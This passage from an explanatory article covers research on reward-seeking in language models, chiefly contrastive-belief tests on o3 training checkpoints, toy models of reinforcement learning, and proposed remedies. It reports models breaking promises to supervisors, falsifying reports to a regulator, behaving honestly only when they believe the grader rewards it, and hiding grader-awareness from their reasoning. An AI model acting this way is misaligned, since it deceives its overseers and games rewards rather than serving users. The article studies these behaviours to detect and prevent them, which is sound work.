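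For the coding-style results, the researchers report most gaps in log-odds, defined as log(R / (1 − R)) for a rate R, which keep a strong effect visible when a model already shows the behaviour nearly all the time. For example, a rise from 95% to 99% is 6 points smaller than a rise from 50% to 60%, but it multiplies the odds by 5.2 rather than 1.5.

### Checking the test on models with known aims

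Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model aims at, so a gap in the grader's favour could come from a flaw in the test. To check, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, one to flatter the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which party each version had been trained to flatter.

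They also tested two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to game their rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that for list comprehensions the gap rose from an average of 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but far less in a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise agreed with Redwood's impression that the Kimi model had learned the behaviour only weakly.

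The rise to 86 points is informative because the test tasks offered nothing to exploit. After Redwood trained the model to cheat, the model also became more inclined to adopt a harmless style that it believed the grader liked. But the unmodified model already favoured the grader by 33 points, so a positive gap alone does not show that a model was trained to cheat.

### What happened to o3 during training

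The main experiments used checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, whether the other party was the user, the leadership or European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, the gap changed comparatively little.

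That comparison answers the objection that later checkpoints might just make better use of what they have read in the documents because they are more capable. If so, one would expect the gaps between the other parties to have grown too.

Because a preference for loops is harmless, the researchers repeated the test with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish its coding task without it. In one world, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, over about 300 attempts per condition.

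| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both checkpoints broke the promise less often in the second world, where the leadership wanted the task finished, whereas a model that served its developer would have broken it more often there. The gap between the two worlds grew from about 0.75 in log-odds at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. The model often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning. A second evaluation, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

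The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so testing it only under that belief would have made it seem fairly trustworthy.

### How far the results reach

OpenAI never released these checkpoints in this form, and the experiments do not show how much of the effect would remain after safety training. The rise was an average over 14 evaluations, and its strength varied among them. Nearly all the tasks involved coding, where reinforcement learning has been most intense and where tests give clear cues about what earns reward. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

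The documents also had unintended effects on behaviour. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the checkpoint had before reading any documents. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty and promises made the model more honest, regardless of who was said to want honesty. Because both copies read such text, this effect should largely cancel out in the gap between them, but the separate rates of 40% and 24% are poor estimates of how the model normally behaves. In the late checkpoint, the rate of 87% was close to the rate before the documents, and nearly all the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, as one would expect if the model had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

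A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers matched the two sets of documents in length, number and tone, but acknowledge that some other difference could favour one party. On some tasks, the models seldom recalled the new beliefs, and a belief can't affect behaviour if the model doesn't recall it. The fictional grader must also match whatever the model represents as its grader.

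A model trained to hold the belief can still recognise a task as a test. Recognition alone would affect both copies equally and produce no gap between them. But a model that suspected the test's purpose could side with the developer in both worlds, which would hide its reward-seeking. The researchers searched all their transcripts for signs that a model doubted its new beliefs and found no clear case, though this can't rule out unexpressed doubts.

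*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently applied the method to Olmo 3, a well-documented open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and the new beliefs may not have taken hold, or Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too limited to produce the effect. Still, the result counts against Meinke's statement that models now become reward-seeking "pretty convergently", at least if that is meant to cover every model trained this way. The o3 result shows that reinforcement learning can have this effect, but not how often it does.

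### Why training might favour thinking about the grader

An agent can collect high rewards without any notion of a grader. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every situation it meets in training. So we need to explain why an agent would come to think about its grader at all.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning gives more influence to cognitive patterns that go along with high reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of these patterns as computations inside an AI that influence its actions, such as one that makes a robot grab any rubbish in the centre of its view.

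*Physics of RL*, an online post, turns this into a toy model. It sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve thinking about the grader and those that do not. If p is the share that do, the agent's average reward is

p × (average reward when it thinks about the grader) + (1 − p) × (average reward when it does not)

The agent relies on local skill, meaning know-how that works for one kind of task, when it does not think about the grader. On a single kind of task, it can do better by thinking about the grader if this earns more from the start and local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if the two start level and thinking about the grader improves its results faster.

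There is some evidence that an agent earns more reward by taking the grader into account. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

Variety matters because the habit of thinking about the grader may carry over to new kinds of task when local skill does not. A simplified version of the model shows the effect. Suppose an agent thinks about its grader in 1% of attempts, and those attempts always earn 0.8 on average. On a new kind of task its other attempts earn 0.5, and each round of practice adds 0.1 until they earn 0.8 too. Suppose also that each round multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by the ratio of the two rewards. Over the first three rounds, the odds grow by a factor of

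0.8/0.5 × 0.8/0.6 × 0.8/0.7 = 2.44

After that the rewards are equal, and the odds stop growing. But when the agent moves on to another kind of task, its local skill resets to 0.5 and the odds grow by the same factor again. The table shows the same 30 rounds of training divided among different numbers of tasks.

| Kinds of task | Rounds on each | Attempts in which the agent ends up thinking about the grader |
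|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 10 | 13% |
| 5 | 6 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 99% |

In the post's full model, the agent also improves faster at whatever it does more often, which holds back a rare habit. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more different tasks the agent has to train on before the habit takes over. Each tenfold drop in the habit's starting share multiplies the number of tasks needed by about the same factor.

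Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and these measurements could help test them.

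### The usual case for variety

Designers vary the training tasks to defeat shortcuts that work in only one setting and to help agents do well on tasks they have never practised. But variety favours any strategy that works everywhere, and that applies equally to "do what the instruction asks" and "do what the grader rewards".

The result in the table therefore depends on the assumption that local skill doesn't carry over at all. If it carried over completely, thinking about the grader would have an advantage only on the first kind of task, and the share would stay at 2.4% however many kinds followed. The share would also stay at 2.4% if the habit of thinking about the grader didn't carry over. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same commenter wanted the model to include the effort of thinking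 about the grader, which wouldn't be worthwhile if the agent still had to master each task. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in one way never helps with doing it the other way.

If both general strategies are available, which one spreads depends on the tasks where they earn different rewards. Suppose that in 5 of every 100 tasks, the grader rewards something other than what the instruction asks. An agent that always follows the instruction earns 0.95 on average, and a reward-seeking agent, which always satisfies the grader, earns 1. Under the same rule, 100 rounds multiply the odds of reward-seeking by (1/0.95)^100, or about 169, so a starting share of 1% grows to 63%. If every grader rewarded what the instruction asks, the share would stay at 1%. Real agents can be wrong about what a grader rewards, which would make reward-seeking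 earn less than it does in this example.

The o3 experiments don't settle the matter because they followed a single training run over time and did not compare more varied training with less. *Physics of RL* proposes a direct test on small models. Researchers would first train a model to think about graders fairly often, then apply reinforcement learning with different numbers of environments. This would show whether training on more environments lets the habit take over from a weaker start.

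### Proposed remedies

The standard way to correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal is to add training situations in which that goal earns less reward. This works for an agent that runs to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin, because the designer can move the coin. It may not work for an agent that seeks reward, because a grader must score every situation the designer adds, and an agent that correctly predicts the grader will score well there too. Training may then teach the agent only what this grader rewards in this situation. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which training against misbehaviour carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

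Repairing the graders removes the advantage that reward-seeking has in flawed tasks, though designers rarely find every flaw. In the example with 100 tasks, repairs would stop the habit from spreading but would not remove it from an agent that already had it.

Designers can instead change the training instructions to permit the behaviour that the grader rewards, a method called inoculation prompting. If a coding agent can earn reward by writing the expected answers into its code, designers tell it that this is acceptable during training. The agent then follows its instructions when it takes the shortcut, so the reward no longer teaches it to disobey. Designers leave out the permission when the agent goes into use, and hope the agent stops taking the shortcut.

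In the same example, an agent that follows instructions would now take the shortcut in the five flawed tasks and score 1 on every task, so a reward-seeking agent would not outscore it. The evidence for the method is moderately good. Højmark and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 as evidence that the method partly prevents training on flawed rewards from making models misbehave more widely. They also cite research from 2026 in which models trained this way still carried unwanted behaviour over to new situations.

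The method has another weakness as a remedy for reward-seeking: once the rewarded behaviour is also permitted, following the instruction and satisfying the grader earn the same reward again, so nothing in training discourages an agent that already works for the grader. Designers also have to guess which shortcuts need permission. If they miss one, training still rewards disobedience, and if they give permission everywhere, the agent gets little practice at working without it.

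A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggested rewarding agents for keeping their reasoning on the task, but called this a "band-aid fix". That caution seems right, because the reward might only teach a model to leave the grader out of its written reasoning. Monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 indicated that a model can be aware of its grader without writing about it.

Other proposals try to strengthen better habits. The research group Geodesic focuses on what a model is like before heavy reinforcement learning begins. Its post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, which suggests strengthening good habits earlier in training so that reinforcement learning builds on them rather than on a habit of thinking about graders.

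OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated this with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. The small model GPT-OSS-20B improved on tests of those traits in areas outside its training, on other alignment tests, and under prompts that pushed it to adopt a harmful persona. Other models improved much less, which the researchers attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. A reward-seeking model that had learned that graders like truthfulness would also score higher on such tests. Repeating the test with opposite beliefs before and after this training would show whether the model had become more truthful or only better informed about its graders.

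Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring reward-seeking at checkpoints throughout training, not only in the finished model. A developer who saw the gap widen could stop training and look for the tasks responsible while they were still easy to change. Training the model to narrow the gap would be riskier, because the test would then become another grader for the model to satisfy.
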